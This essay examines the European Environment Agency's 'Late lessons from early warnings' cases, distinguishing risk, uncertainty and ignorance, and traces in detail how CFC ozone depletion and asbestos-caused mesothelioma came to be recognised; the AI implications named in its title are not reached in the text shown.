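# Unforeseen harms of technology in the "Late lessons from early warnings" cases, and what they imply for AI

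## What are the "Late lessons" reports, and what do they mean by ignorance?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a two-volume collection of case histories of chemicals, technologies and industrial practices that turned out to be harmful. The agency, which supplies the European Union and its member states with environmental information, published the volumes in 2001 and 2013. A typical chapter follows one hazard, such as asbestos or mad cow disease, from the first signs of trouble until governments acted. *Late lessons* mainly defends the precautionary principle, the rule that governments may act against a serious or irreversible threat before they have strong proof of it.

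The editors also claim that in some of the cases, serious harm came from an effect that nobody had thought of when the technology came into use. Even a careful risk estimate cannot include such an effect. The editors illustrate the claim with a handful of examples but do not check it case by case. Whether it holds depends on what they meant by ignorance, and quite heavily on when each technology came into use and when someone first thought of its harmful effect.

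### The two volumes

Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, assembled fourteen cases. Poul Harremoës, an environmental engineer at the Technical University of Denmark, chaired the editorial team, and David Gee had started the project at the agency. The period runs from 1896, the year of the first reports of radiation injuries, to 2000. The subjects are:

- fisheries, radiation, benzene and asbestos;
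- PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls, insulating fluids for electrical equipment);
- halocarbons, the family of gases that includes chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans;
- DES (diethylstilboestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage);
- antibiotics in animal feed, and growth hormones for livestock;
- sulphur dioxide, and MTBE (methyl tert-butyl ether, a petrol additive that replaced lead);
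- the pollution of the Great Lakes;
- tributyltin or TBT, a poison in ship paint;
- BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease).

The second volume has twenty case studies, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2013). That fits the total of thirty-four for both volumes in *More or less precaution?*, Gee's chapter in the second volume (European Environment Agency, 2013). The second volume added old hazards, including leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke, and some that were still in dispute, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology.

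Lead and the insecticide DDT have chapters only in the 2013 volume. Thalidomide has no chapter in either volume, although writers often cite it alongside the agency's cases. It was a sedative of the late 1950s that caused severe malformations in children whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. The introduction to the 2001 volume lists thalidomide, lead and the Aral Sea as disasters the editors had not looked at.

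The editors set four questions for the 2001 chapters. When did the first credible scientific early warning appear? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, and when? What costs and benefits followed, and for whom? What can later decision-makers learn? The 2013 chapters followed a list of seven. The question about costs and benefits was the hardest to answer, partly because most contributors were technical specialists, not economists. The answers about timing were clearer. In many cases effective action came years or decades after the warning, and in some it came more than a century later.

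An early warning, in this sense, is the first credible evidence or argument that a technology may be harmful, whereas a first proposal is the earliest known statement that it might cause a particular effect. For CFCs, both came in 1974, when chemists published a mechanism by which the gases could deplete the ozone layer. For asbestos, the early warning came long before the first proposal of one of its worst effects. The agency dates the warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the jagged dust injured people who breathed it. Her report did not suggest mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen that the agency treats as unknown in connection with asbestos until 1959. A technology can therefore have a prominent early warning and still have an effect that nobody has thought of. Because the chapter authors had to look for the first warning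 of potential harm, their chapters do not always date the first proposal of the worst harm, which is often hard to find.

Two features of the method affect how far readers can rely on the histories. First, most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on halocarbons, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, a co-author on asbestos, had helped to set up the first British register of mesothelioma cases. The European Environment Agency disclosed this and asked the authors to judge past decisions by "the spirit of the times". Second, the cases are by design hazards that experts now understand well. All fourteen cases in the first volume are what the editors call false negatives, real hazards that governments and others once regarded as harmless. The second volume added a study of 88 alleged false alarms.

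From the fourteen cases the editors distilled twelve lessons, which the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) reprints. In shortened form:

1. Acknowledge ignorance, as well as risk and uncertainty, and respond to it.
2. Pay for long-term monitoring and for research into early warnings.
3. Look for blind spots and gaps in the science.
4. Remove obstacles to learning between disciplines.
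5. Make sure that appraisals reflect real conditions of use.
6. Examine the claimed benefits along with the risks.
7. Compare alternatives, and favour diverse and adaptable technologies so that surprises cost less.
8. Use lay and local knowledge as well as specialist expertise.
9. Take the assumptions and values of different social groups into account.
10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties, but still listen to those parties.
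11. Remove institutional obstacles to learning and action.
12. Act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of analysing without end.

The first lesson in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concerns ignorance, but most of the later ones concern knowledge that somebody already has or could get by looking. In the concluding chapter, the editors describe most of the lessons as improvements in the supply and use of information, and concede that no set of lessons can remove the consequences of ignorance.

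### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

*Twelve late lessons*, the chapter in which the editors of the European Environment Agency's 2001 report drew their conclusions, defines risk, uncertainty and ignorance in a box. Under risk, a decision-maker can list all the possible outcomes and has adequate grounds for giving each a probability. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker can still list the outcomes but lacks adequate grounds for the probabilities, perhaps because the activity is new or its setting too variable. Under ignorance, the decision-maker cannot list all the possible outcomes.

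A little notation shows why the last condition is worse than it may sound. Suppose a technology has *n* possible harmful outcomes, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and sizes of harm *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. Its expected harm is then

*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

With risk, one can calculate the sum. With uncertainty, one can write out its terms but doesn't know the probabilities, though one can try different values and see how much the total changes. With ignorance, the sum is missing a term for an outcome nobody has thought of, so the total is the same as if that outcome were impossible. One can add a catch-all term for "something else", but there is no evidence for setting its probability or size.

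The editors attached dated examples to the three states, and paired each state with a type of action.

| State | What people know | Example from the 2001 volume | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Outcomes and probabilities | Asbestos as a cause of lung disease and cancers, from 1965 | Prevention: end exposure to the dust |
| Uncertainty | Outcomes, but not probabilities | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 | Precautionary prevention: reduce exposure |
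| Ignorance | Not all the outcomes | CFCs and ozone before 1974; asbestos and mesothelioma before 1959 | Precaution: monitor widely, treat traits such as persistence as warning signs, avoid technological monopolies |

Asbestos appears twice because each state describes what people know about one effect at one date, so a single material can be in several states at once. The revised table of 2013 shows this more clearly. In it, the European Environment Agency moved the start of "risk" for asbestos back to 1930 and left mesothelioma under "ignorance" until 1959. On that dating, asbestos was a known risk for almost thirty years while one of its effects was still unknown. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether society was ignorant about asbestos, or about CFCs, without specifying an effect and a year.

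Gee also distinguishes ignorance from a gap in knowledge, which researchers know about and can design a study to fill. Ignorance, as he uses the word, covers "unknown unknowns", and more research may well reveal more of them. He suggests that regulators consider the ratio of knowledge to ignorance in a field, which he takes to be high for lead and low for nanotechnology. He accepts that nobody can quantify this ratio, so it is probably best read as a reminder that some fields are young.

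The agency does not always keep to its own definitions. The 2013 table gives the speed at which the Greenland ice sheet was melting as an example of ignorance before 2007. But scientists knew that ice sheets melt and were wrong only about the rate, which looks like uncertainty by the 2001 definition. The distinction matters for the cases because a wider margin of safety can allow for a known effect that turns out larger than expected, but people can't tell where to put a margin for an effect they don't know exists.

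### Where the distinction came from

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The third category, ignorance, reached the European Environment Agency largely through two of its editors. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, had reported in 1999 on managing technological risk for the European Scientific Technology Observatory, and the agency took its initial framework from that project. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, had been writing since the early 1990s about what risk assessments leave out.

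Wynne's influence shows in a passage on public opinion. Surveys about genetically modified organisms on both sides of the Atlantic suggested to the editors that lay people understand the difference between uncertainty and ignorance fairly well. People worried about effects that the science had not considered, but officials responded with more research on the uncertainties they had already identified, which did not address that worry. The argument is plausible, though the editors were relying partly on their own work, since Wynne had led one of the surveys.

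The 2001 volume also took up an idea from Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer, who argued in 1994 that people can learn the full consequences of an innovation only by using society and the wider environment as the laboratory. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has since argued, similarly, that introducing a new technology is a social experiment and should meet ethical conditions as other experiments do. The reasoning is that a laboratory test covers a limited number of animals or volunteers, for a limited time, at certain doses, and its designers choose what to measure. An effect that takes thirty years to develop, strikes one person in a hundred thousand, or happens in the stratosphere can show up only once the product is in wide use.

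This falls short of a proper experiment in some ways, because an experimenter records results, keeps a comparison group and can stop the experiment. The editors point out that nobody systematically monitored asbestos workers' health in the early twentieth century, although the techniques existed. With CFCs, the whole planet was exposed, so there was no comparison group.

Latency and persistence increase the harm done by waiting for an effect to appear, though they don't make the effect harder to imagine. Latency is the time between exposure and visible harm. Suppose a substance causes a disease thirty years after exposure, and people start using it in year 0. The first cases appear in year 30. Even if the government bans the substance that same day, people exposed between year 0 and year 30 will keep falling ill until year 60. In the preface to the volume that Harremoës and colleagues edited,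 the agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, called such delayed harms "pipelines" and gave asbestos cancers and damage to the ozone layer as examples. Persistence is how long a substance lasts in the environment before it breaks down. It prolongs the harm further because exposure continues after production stops.

### Who was ignorant?

The European Environment Agency distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. In societal ignorance, the sense used so far, nobody has the relevant knowledge. In institutional ignorance, which is milder, somebody in society has the knowledge but it does not reach the people who decide. Societal ignorance calls for research, and for technologies diverse enough that no single surprise does too much damage. The remedy for institutional ignorance is better communication, which is usually cheaper.

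MTBE is a clear example of institutional ignorance. Refiners added it to petrol in place of lead, and the people who appraised it were experts on engines, combustion and air quality. But MTBE leaks from petrol stations' storage tanks, persists in groundwater, and gives water a strong taste and smell. According to the editors, information about water pollution was available at the time, but the appraisers essentially disregarded it. Including a water chemist in the appraisal might have been enough to prevent this oversight.

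However, "disregarded" information is hard to count as ignorance. The editors say in their summary of the cases that either information did not reach decision-makers early enough or decision-makers discounted it. Only the first is ignorance in any ordinary sense. A minister who has read a warning and set it aside has made a judgement about it, perhaps a bad or self-interested one. Norway accepted in 1976 that sulphur emissions were causing serious environmental damage, but the British authorities did not acknowledge the causal link until 1985. They doubted results from abroad for much of that time, so it would be odd to say that they lacked the information.

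The label "societal ignorance" is also open to question. The editors give BSE as an example, but they report in the same chapter that American officials barred animals with scrapie, a related disease of sheep, from food in the 1970s. The scientific evidence behind that decision was equally available in Britain.

### Surprise and neglect

In discussing their first lesson, the 2001 volume's editors write that "Surprise is inevitable", but in the introduction to the same chapter they say that in many of the cases adequate information about the hazard existed well before decisive regulation. In the preface, Jiménez Beltrán ranked the lack of political will above the lack of trusted information as a cause of delay. The agency put more emphasis on neglected evidence in 2013, when it found more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action in its nine new histories of health hazards.

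The two claims are partly about the same cases. The European Environment Agency calls CFCs a very strong candidate for a case of decades-long ignorance, and it calls the effect of DES on the children of treated women a complete surprise. But it also lists halocarbons (which include CFCs), DES and asbestos among the hazards for which knowledge was available long before regulators acted.

Most of the conflict disappears if we divide each history at the point when someone first proposed the harm. Nobody had suggested that CFCs could harm the ozone layer until 1974, when the idea was published in *Nature*. Many governments then waited more than a decade for proof. Both claims can therefore be true of the same substance in different periods. The remaining conflict is over the earlier period. The editors hold that CFCs, PCBs and MTBE gave warning signs from the outset, because they were new, long-lasting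 and bound to spread, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. That may have been a reason for caution, but it didn't point to any particular effect, and someone who reasoned this way in 1930 would still have had no reason to look at the ozone layer.

Three questions help to sort the cases, and each has to be asked of a particular effect at the time when people adopted the technology:

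- Had anyone proposed the effect?
- Did existing knowledge contain the pieces from which someone could have worked it out?
- Did those who decided have those pieces?

If nobody had proposed the effect and the knowledge needed to infer it did not exist, the case is one of full societal ignorance, and more diligence would not have helped. If nobody had proposed it but the necessary knowledge was scattered across disciplines, the effect was unconceived but conceivable, and a different group of people could have made the connection. If knowledge of the effect existed but the decision-makers lacked it, the ignorance was institutional. If they had it and went ahead, ignorance of the effect does not explain the harm, and we have to look at how they read the evidence or at their interests.

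The question about the pieces is the most likely to mislead, because anyone who knows the outcome can pick the relevant facts out of an old literature and make the inference look simple. People at the time had the same facts mixed in with thousands of others, many of which pointed to dangers that never came. A fair answer has to show that the facts were in print when the technology came into use and that someone at the time had a reason to put them together.

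## Could anyone have foreseen that CFCs would damage the ozone layer?

When CFCs came into use around 1930, almost certainly no one could have foreseen that they would damage the ozone layer. Chemists lacked several of the facts they needed to work this out, and the last of those emerged only in the early 1970s. By contrast, some of the evidence that could have pointed to the Antarctic ozone hole was available before scientists discovered it, yet the hole surprised scientists who already believed that CFCs were depleting ozone.

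### A safer refrigerant

Early household refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* describes the refrigerants of the time as flammable, corrosive and toxic, sometimes fatally. CFCs, which contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, don't burn and are barely toxic. Chemists first made them for refrigerators in 1928, according to *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006), a review by Rowland, one of the two chemists who later identified the danger. By 1938 Freon, the best-known brand, had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, car air conditioners and plastic foams, and demand grew by 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1975.

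CFCs were safe indoors because they react with almost nothing, and for the same reason they last a very long time outdoors. The lower atmosphere normally gets rid of gases in a few ways. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine within about an hour. Rain washes out soluble gases such as hydrogen chloride within a few months. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of the water molecule, reacts with almost any compound that has a carbon-hydrogen bond. CFCs are transparent to the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, barely dissolve in water and have no carbon-hydrogen bonds, so none of these processes removes them.

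Methyl chloride, one of the poisonous gases that CFCs replaced, has carbon-hydrogen bonds, which CFCs lack, and lasts about 1.3 years in the air. Rowland gives 45 years for CFC-11 and 100 years for CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. In that time air currents carry them up into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 15 and 50 km. Turbulence mixes gases of all weights together, though critics later objected that a gas almost five times as heavy as air could not rise that far. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect stratospheric air and found CFC-11 at the heights and in the amounts that Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina had calculated.

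At an altitude of about 30 km, a CFC molecule is above 98 per cent of the atmosphere, so oxygen and ozone no longer shield it from the shortest ultraviolet wavelengths, which are energetic enough to break it apart.

### How one chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules

Ozone (O₃) is rare even in the ozone layer, where it makes up at most about one molecule in 100,000. The geophysicist Sydney Chapman explained in 1930 how sunlight maintains it. Ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, and each atom joins another O₂ to make ozone. Light also splits ozone, but the freed atom usually joins an O₂ again, so the total hardly changes. In Chapman's scheme ozone disappears for good only when it meets a free oxygen atom:

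O + O₃ → 2 O₂

Chlorine provides a faster route to the same result. First, ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC, here CFC-11:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

The chlorine atom then reacts with ozone to make chlorine monoxide (ClO), and the ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

If we add these last two reactions and cancel whatever appears on both sides, we get O + O₃ → 2 O₂ again. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat the process, which makes it a catalyst.

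How often the cycle repeats depends on what else the chlorine atom reacts with. The atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, so on average it would destroy about 1,000 ozone molecules before methane turns it into hydrogen chloride and interrupts the cycle. Hydroxyl later breaks up the hydrogen chloride, and the freed chlorine starts destroying ozone again. This continues until the chlorine drifts down to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it. Some rounds cause no net loss of ozone, because ClO can also react with nitric oxide, and the products soon lead to new ozone.

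Someone who knew that CFCs reached the stratosphere and released chlorine there, but didn't know about the catalytic cycle, would have had little reason to worry. In 1971 roughly 50 of every trillion molecules in the air were CFC-11. Where ozone is most plentiful, there were about 200,000 ozone molecules for each molecule of CFC-11. If every chlorine atom had destroyed only one ozone molecule, the complete breakdown of all that CFC-11 would have removed about 0.002 per cent of the ozone.

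### Which piece was missing, and until when

Chapman's scheme involved only oxygen, and for about thirty years it matched the measurements reasonably well. Better data then suggested that the atmosphere held perhaps half as much ozone as the scheme predicted, so something else had to be destroying it. In the mid-1960s researchers proposed a catalytic cycle involving hydroxyl. This introduced catalysis to the study of ozone, but the cycle worked mainly above the altitudes where most of the ozone lies.

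In 1969, specialists were still not thinking about chlorine. At a symposium in Heidelberg that year, the ozone researcher Hans-Ulrich Dütsch described stratospheric chemistry with 17 reactions among eight substances, all made only of hydrogen, oxygen or both. He called these the only reactions of importance. Rowland quotes this to illustrate the state of the field, and it is better evidence than later recollections because Dütsch wrote it without hindsight.

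In 1970 Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, showed that nitrous oxide, an unreactive gas from soils and oceans, rises into the stratosphere and produces nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone catalytically. Molina and Rowland made nearly the same argument four years later, with CFCs in place of nitrous oxide and chlorine in place of nitrogen oxides. The subject soon became politically important because supersonic airliners would release nitrogen oxides directly into the stratosphere. In 1971 the US Congress ordered a large research programme on the aircraft's effects, which greatly increased knowledge of the hydrogen and nitrogen cycles.

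Also in 1971, the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFC-11 in every air sample he took on a voyage from England to Antarctica. He could do so because he had invented a detector about a million times more sensitive to some compounds than earlier instruments. The amount in the air was close to the total that industry had ever made, so hardly any could have broken down. Yet he and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

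Rowland heard about the measurements in 1972 and wondered what eventually happened to such a stable molecule. He had spent his career on radioactivity, and Molina, who joined him in 1973, had worked on chemical lasers. Neither had significant experience of atmospheric chemistry. In June 1974 they reported in *Nature* that sunlight destroys CFCs in the stratosphere and that the chlorine then destroys ozone. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had identified the same chlorine cycle while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned Space Shuttle. They did not connect it with CFCs, but two groups had reached the chlorine chemistry at about the same time from different starting points, which suggests to me that someone else would soon have made the discovery without Rowland.

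The last piece of knowledge needed to foresee the damage was chlorine's catalytic role in the stratosphere, which nobody identified until 1973 or 1974. Ronald Norrish and G. H. J. Neville had reported in 1934 that chlorine and light together break down ozone. But nobody then had detected CFCs in the open air, or shown that an unreactive gas from the ground could control ozone 30 km up, so people had no reason to look in the laboratory literature on chlorine for a hazard of refrigerators.

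When CFCs were adopted, nobody had proposed that they would deplete the ozone layer. Too little was known to infer it, and the people who decided to use CFCs could not have obtained the missing knowledge. This was societal ignorance in the full sense. From about 1971 enough was known for someone to conceive of the effect, but for some three years nobody did. The European Environment Agency therefore has good reason to treat CFCs before 1974 as a strong candidate for ignorance.

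Farman was less forgiving in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, where he wrote that society had hurried past signs of a dead end, and that a way out was within reach more through good luck than good judgement. This criticism is fair for the years after 1974. Before then, the main warning sign was that CFCs were persistent, which did not suggest that they would damage ozone.

### The ozone hole as a second surprise

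The agency's editors also write that, before 1974, people did not appreciate even the possibility of an "ozone hole". This conflates two effects that scientists identified at different times. Molina and Rowland had proposed a gradual, worldwide thinning, strongest at around 35 to 40 km. Their calculations, extended to the mid-twenty-first century, gave an eventual loss of 10 per cent or more. They did not predict that much of the ozone over one continent would vanish every spring, and EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* reports that nobody else had either.

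By the early 1980s, scientists expected even smaller losses. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that global average total ozone was expected to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade. Natural variation would have hidden such a change for ten years or longer. The models behind these forecasts usually treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° north. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), of the British Antarctic Survey, complained in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that people often accepted such results by default as estimates for the whole world.

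Their own measurements came from Halley Bay, a British station on the Antarctic coast that had recorded ozone since the 1950s. The unit is the Dobson unit: 300 units would form a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at ordinary surface pressure. Rowland gives these averages from the station's records:

| Period | October (spring) | January (summer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1966 | 304 | 319 |
| 1967–1977 | 284 | 313 |
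| 1978–1988 | 218 | 298 |
| 1989–1999 | 142 | 277 |

Between the second period and the third, the October average fell by 23 per cent and the summer average by 5 per cent. A single station in a single month is not directly comparable with a global average, but that difference cannot plausibly explain the gap between 1 per cent a decade and 23 per cent. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-wrote the paper, at first thought the decline might be peculiar to Antarctica and of purely scientific interest, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

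The models lacked reactions that take place on the surfaces of cloud particles. Solomon, Garcia, Rowland and colleagues (1986), in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, showed that reactions between gases, as chemists then understood them, could not account for the losses, which lay mostly between 10 and 20 km. They proposed clouds as the explanation. Later laboratory and field work filled in the sequence:

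1. For most of the year, much of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not destroy ozone.
2. In winter a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica. In the months of darkness it cools below about −78°C, and thin clouds of water and nitric acid form.
3. On the cloud particles, the two chlorine compounds react with each other: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, and the nitric acid (HNO₃) can stay in the cloud.
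4. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO. With so much nitrogen still in the clouds, little ClO can turn back into chlorine nitrate.

But the ordinary cycle needs free oxygen atoms to turn ClO back into chlorine, and the low spring sun produces very few of them. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina found a cycle that doesn't need them. When ClO is abundant, two ClO molecules combine into ClOOCl, which sunlight breaks up in stages into two chlorine atoms and an oxygen molecule. The chlorine atoms then attack more ozone, so each cycle converts two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen.

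Some researchers thought that air movements or the solar cycle had caused the ozone hole. Flights into the polar air in 1987 provided the best test. On 23 August, a few days after sunlight returned, an aircraft measured very high ClO but almost normal ozone. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone at that altitude had gone, and along the flight path ozone was low almost exactly where ClO was high. A shift in the winds would not easily explain that timing or such a close match.

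Nobody had proposed the ozone hole by 1984, but several of the findings needed to explain it existed. Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that their calculations covered only gases, and that essentially nothing was known about chlorine reactions on stratospheric particles. In Gee's terms this was a gap in knowledge, although nobody knew what effect such reactions would have. Satellite observers had described the polar clouds by 1982. In 1984 Rowland's colleague Haruo Sato found that chlorine nitrate reacts very quickly with hydrogen chloride and with water on the walls of laboratory vessels. I doubt that anyone could have predicted the hole's size, since the ClOOCl cycle was not yet known. But it seems that someone could have warned that polar clouds might make the forecasts wrong.

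### Did NASA set the readings aside?

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. According to the European Environment Agency, the satellite programme detected major depletion before the British announcement, but the results were treated as suspect and set aside. A common version of the story is that a computer program discarded the low readings and nobody noticed until the British paper appeared.

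Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data, give a different account. Their software estimated ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It flagged values far below that range because it could not process them reliably. NASA was about nine months behind in processing the data, so it did not run the October 1983 readings through the software until June 1984. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, dates this to August. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team noticed the many flags within hours and first suspected a fault in the ageing instrument.

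They then checked the readings against the American station at the South Pole, whose figures were normal and about twice as high as the satellite's. The station's figures were wrong, apparently because its operators had misread the instrument, and the operators later withdrew them. Correct South Pole figures for October 1984 agreed with the satellite's, and in December 1984 the NASA team submitted a conference abstract reporting very low Antarctic ozone. The British paper came out the following May, and the NASA team showed its map in Prague in August.

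Both authors have an interest in this version, and Schmidt also works for NASA. Farman's account was less kind. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged something like 70 per cent of the October data while no one was looking. He also thought that NASA had learned of the British results by about January 1985. But the abstract, which Schmidt has posted, is from December 1984, before that date and before the British paper was published. I think it shows that the scientists noticed and investigated the readings, although the software did set them aside, as the agency says.

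Poor communication did more to delay the discovery. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia, reporting values of around 200 units at Halley Bay and asking whether satellites could confirm them. An official replied that he had passed the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. That team looked for ground measurements at the world data centre, which had not received the Halley Bay figures. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, reported low ozone at another Antarctic station in 1984, but his report attracted little notice. For about a year, ignorance about the hole was partly institutional, because different groups held evidence that would have been more convincing together.

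### The Montreal Protocol and the substitutes

In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting ozone-depleting substances. The Open University points out that there was not yet evidence tying the ozone hole to CFCs, so the agreement rested largely on the 1974 theory. Later revisions turned the limits into a ban on production. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to existing policies. Recovery is slow mainly because the CFCs already in the air take decades to break down.

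CFCs also warm the climate, an effect nobody had in mind in 1930. According to IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975 that they are powerful greenhouse gases and could come to rival carbon dioxide as a cause of warming. Phasing them out has therefore also slowed climate change, though that was not the treaty's original purpose.

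Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine and so do not drive the ozone cycle. They also have carbon-hydrogen bonds, which hydroxyl attacks, so they leave the air sooner than CFCs. But many are strong greenhouse gases too. Over a century, HFC-134a, long the standard coolant in car air conditioners, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments amended the Protocol to phase HFCs down. Some HFCs, and the newer coolants that are replacing them, also break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain carries into rivers and groundwater. The acid is extremely persistent, and scientists still disagree about how much harm it may do as it builds up.

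People had already thought of both effects. After Ramanathan's paper, anyone choosing a fluorinated substitute had a reason to check whether it trapped heat, and researchers were studying both the warming and the acid by the early 1990s, as HFC-134a came into wide use. The decision-makers had the relevant knowledge and accepted a smaller or less certain harm to stop a larger one, though they may have misjudged the size of the harm from the acid.

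## Why did asbestos controls miss mesothelioma?

British asbestos controls missed mesothelioma because officials designed them in 1931 to prevent asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that they attributed to long, heavy exposure in factories. Mesothelioma can follow a few months of exposure to the dust, or a childhood near a mine, and appears about forty years later on average. Nobody is known to have suggested by 1931 that asbestos caused it. The government next revised the rules in 1969, nine years after the evidence was published, but still did not take mesothelioma into account when it set the new dust limit.

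### The order of discovery

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. The mineral resists fire and acid and can be spun into yarn, so within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. After Lucy Deane's warning in 1898, other women factory inspectors reported similar harm in 1909 and 1910. In *Asbestos*, the agency's chapter on the mineral, Gee and Greenberg write that nobody refuted these reports and that the authorities ignored them.

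In 1924 the pathologist W. E. Cooke described the lungs of Nellie Kershaw, an asbestos worker from Rochdale in northern England. After more cases followed, the government asked a medical inspector and a factory inspector to investigate. Merewether and Price (1930) reported that the dust caused serious fibrosis of the lungs, in direct proportion to the length of exposure. A quarter of the 363 workers they studied had asbestosis. The share was 66 per cent among those with twenty or more years in the job and zero among those with less than four. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations, along with medical checks and compensation.

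Doctors in the United States, Germany and Britain began to report lung cancer in people with asbestosis in the 1930s, and Germany started to compensate for it in 1943. In Britain, whether asbestos caused lung cancer remained unsettled until *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers* (Doll, 1955), a study of the Rochdale factory. The factory's directors had tried to suppress the study, which found that people who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years had ten times the general population's risk of lung cancer.

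*Protecting the workers*, a history of the British system for certifying asbestos disease, gives these dates:

| Disease | Latency | Discovery | British compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 15 years or more | 1924 | 1931 |
| Lung cancer | 20 years or more | 1955 | 1985 |
| Mesothelioma | 30 years or more | 1960 | 1966 |

The discovery dates are those of the papers that made each link hard to deny, but there were earlier reports for all three diseases. Mesothelioma qualified for compensation long before lung cancer, probably because lung cancer could also be explained by smoking, while asbestos is the only recognised occupational cause of mesothelioma.

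### Wagner's study

The evidence on mesothelioma came from the north-west of South Africa's Cape Province, where companies and families had mined blue asbestos, or crocidolite, since 1893. Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, described 33 people with this tumour of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. They were 22 men and 11 women, aged 31 to 68.

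C. A. Sleggs, who ran a hospital in Kimberley, had become worried about how many of these rare tumours he was seeing. The team had two reasons to suspect asbestos. J. C. Wagner's pathology unit in Johannesburg had found it in the lungs of the first patient, who died in February 1956, and ten of the patients came from a hospital that took suspected tuberculosis cases from a large asbestos-mining area. But the patients included housewives, cattle herders, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant, none of whom worked in an asbestos mine at the time.

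The team therefore traced where each patient had lived and worked, partly by talking to relatives and former colleagues. They linked 28 of the 33 to the Cape asbestos field. Four more had handled asbestos in industry: two insulated locomotive boilers, one insulated steam pipes, and one made fireproof blankets during the Second World War. The relatives of the remaining patient denied any contact with asbestos.

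The paper's case table lists nine of the 33 people as asbestos miners. The other 24, or 73 per cent, had no mining job, although one, a farmer, had spent a month in a mine in 1914 and another man had helped out at one. Three of the 24 had transported asbestos and one had worked in an asbestos warehouse. Most of the others had lived near a mine, a mill or a wagon route, and several had played on the waste dumps as children. One accountant had left the mining town of Kuruman at age seven. His only later contact was auditing an asbestos mine's books, and he died at 35.

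Wagner and colleagues put the latency at 20 to 40 years or more. They were careful about the strength of their evidence. Only ten specimens included lung tissue, and eight of those showed asbestosis. For the other 25 patients, the evidence of exposure was circumstantial. They also had no comparison group, which matters because many healthy people in the district must have lived near the mines too. However, the tumour was very rare elsewhere in South Africa. Apart from this series, pathologists in Johannesburg had not diagnosed one among 10,000 lungs in five years. The four industrial patients had apparently never been to the district, which also made some other local cause less likely.

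By the end of June 1960 the team had 47 cases, 45 of them with possible exposure to crocidolite, the figures given in the agency's chapter. Studies in other countries soon supported the link. In London, Newhouse and Thompson used hospital records from 1917 to 1964 to study 76 mesotheliomas. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos causes the disease.

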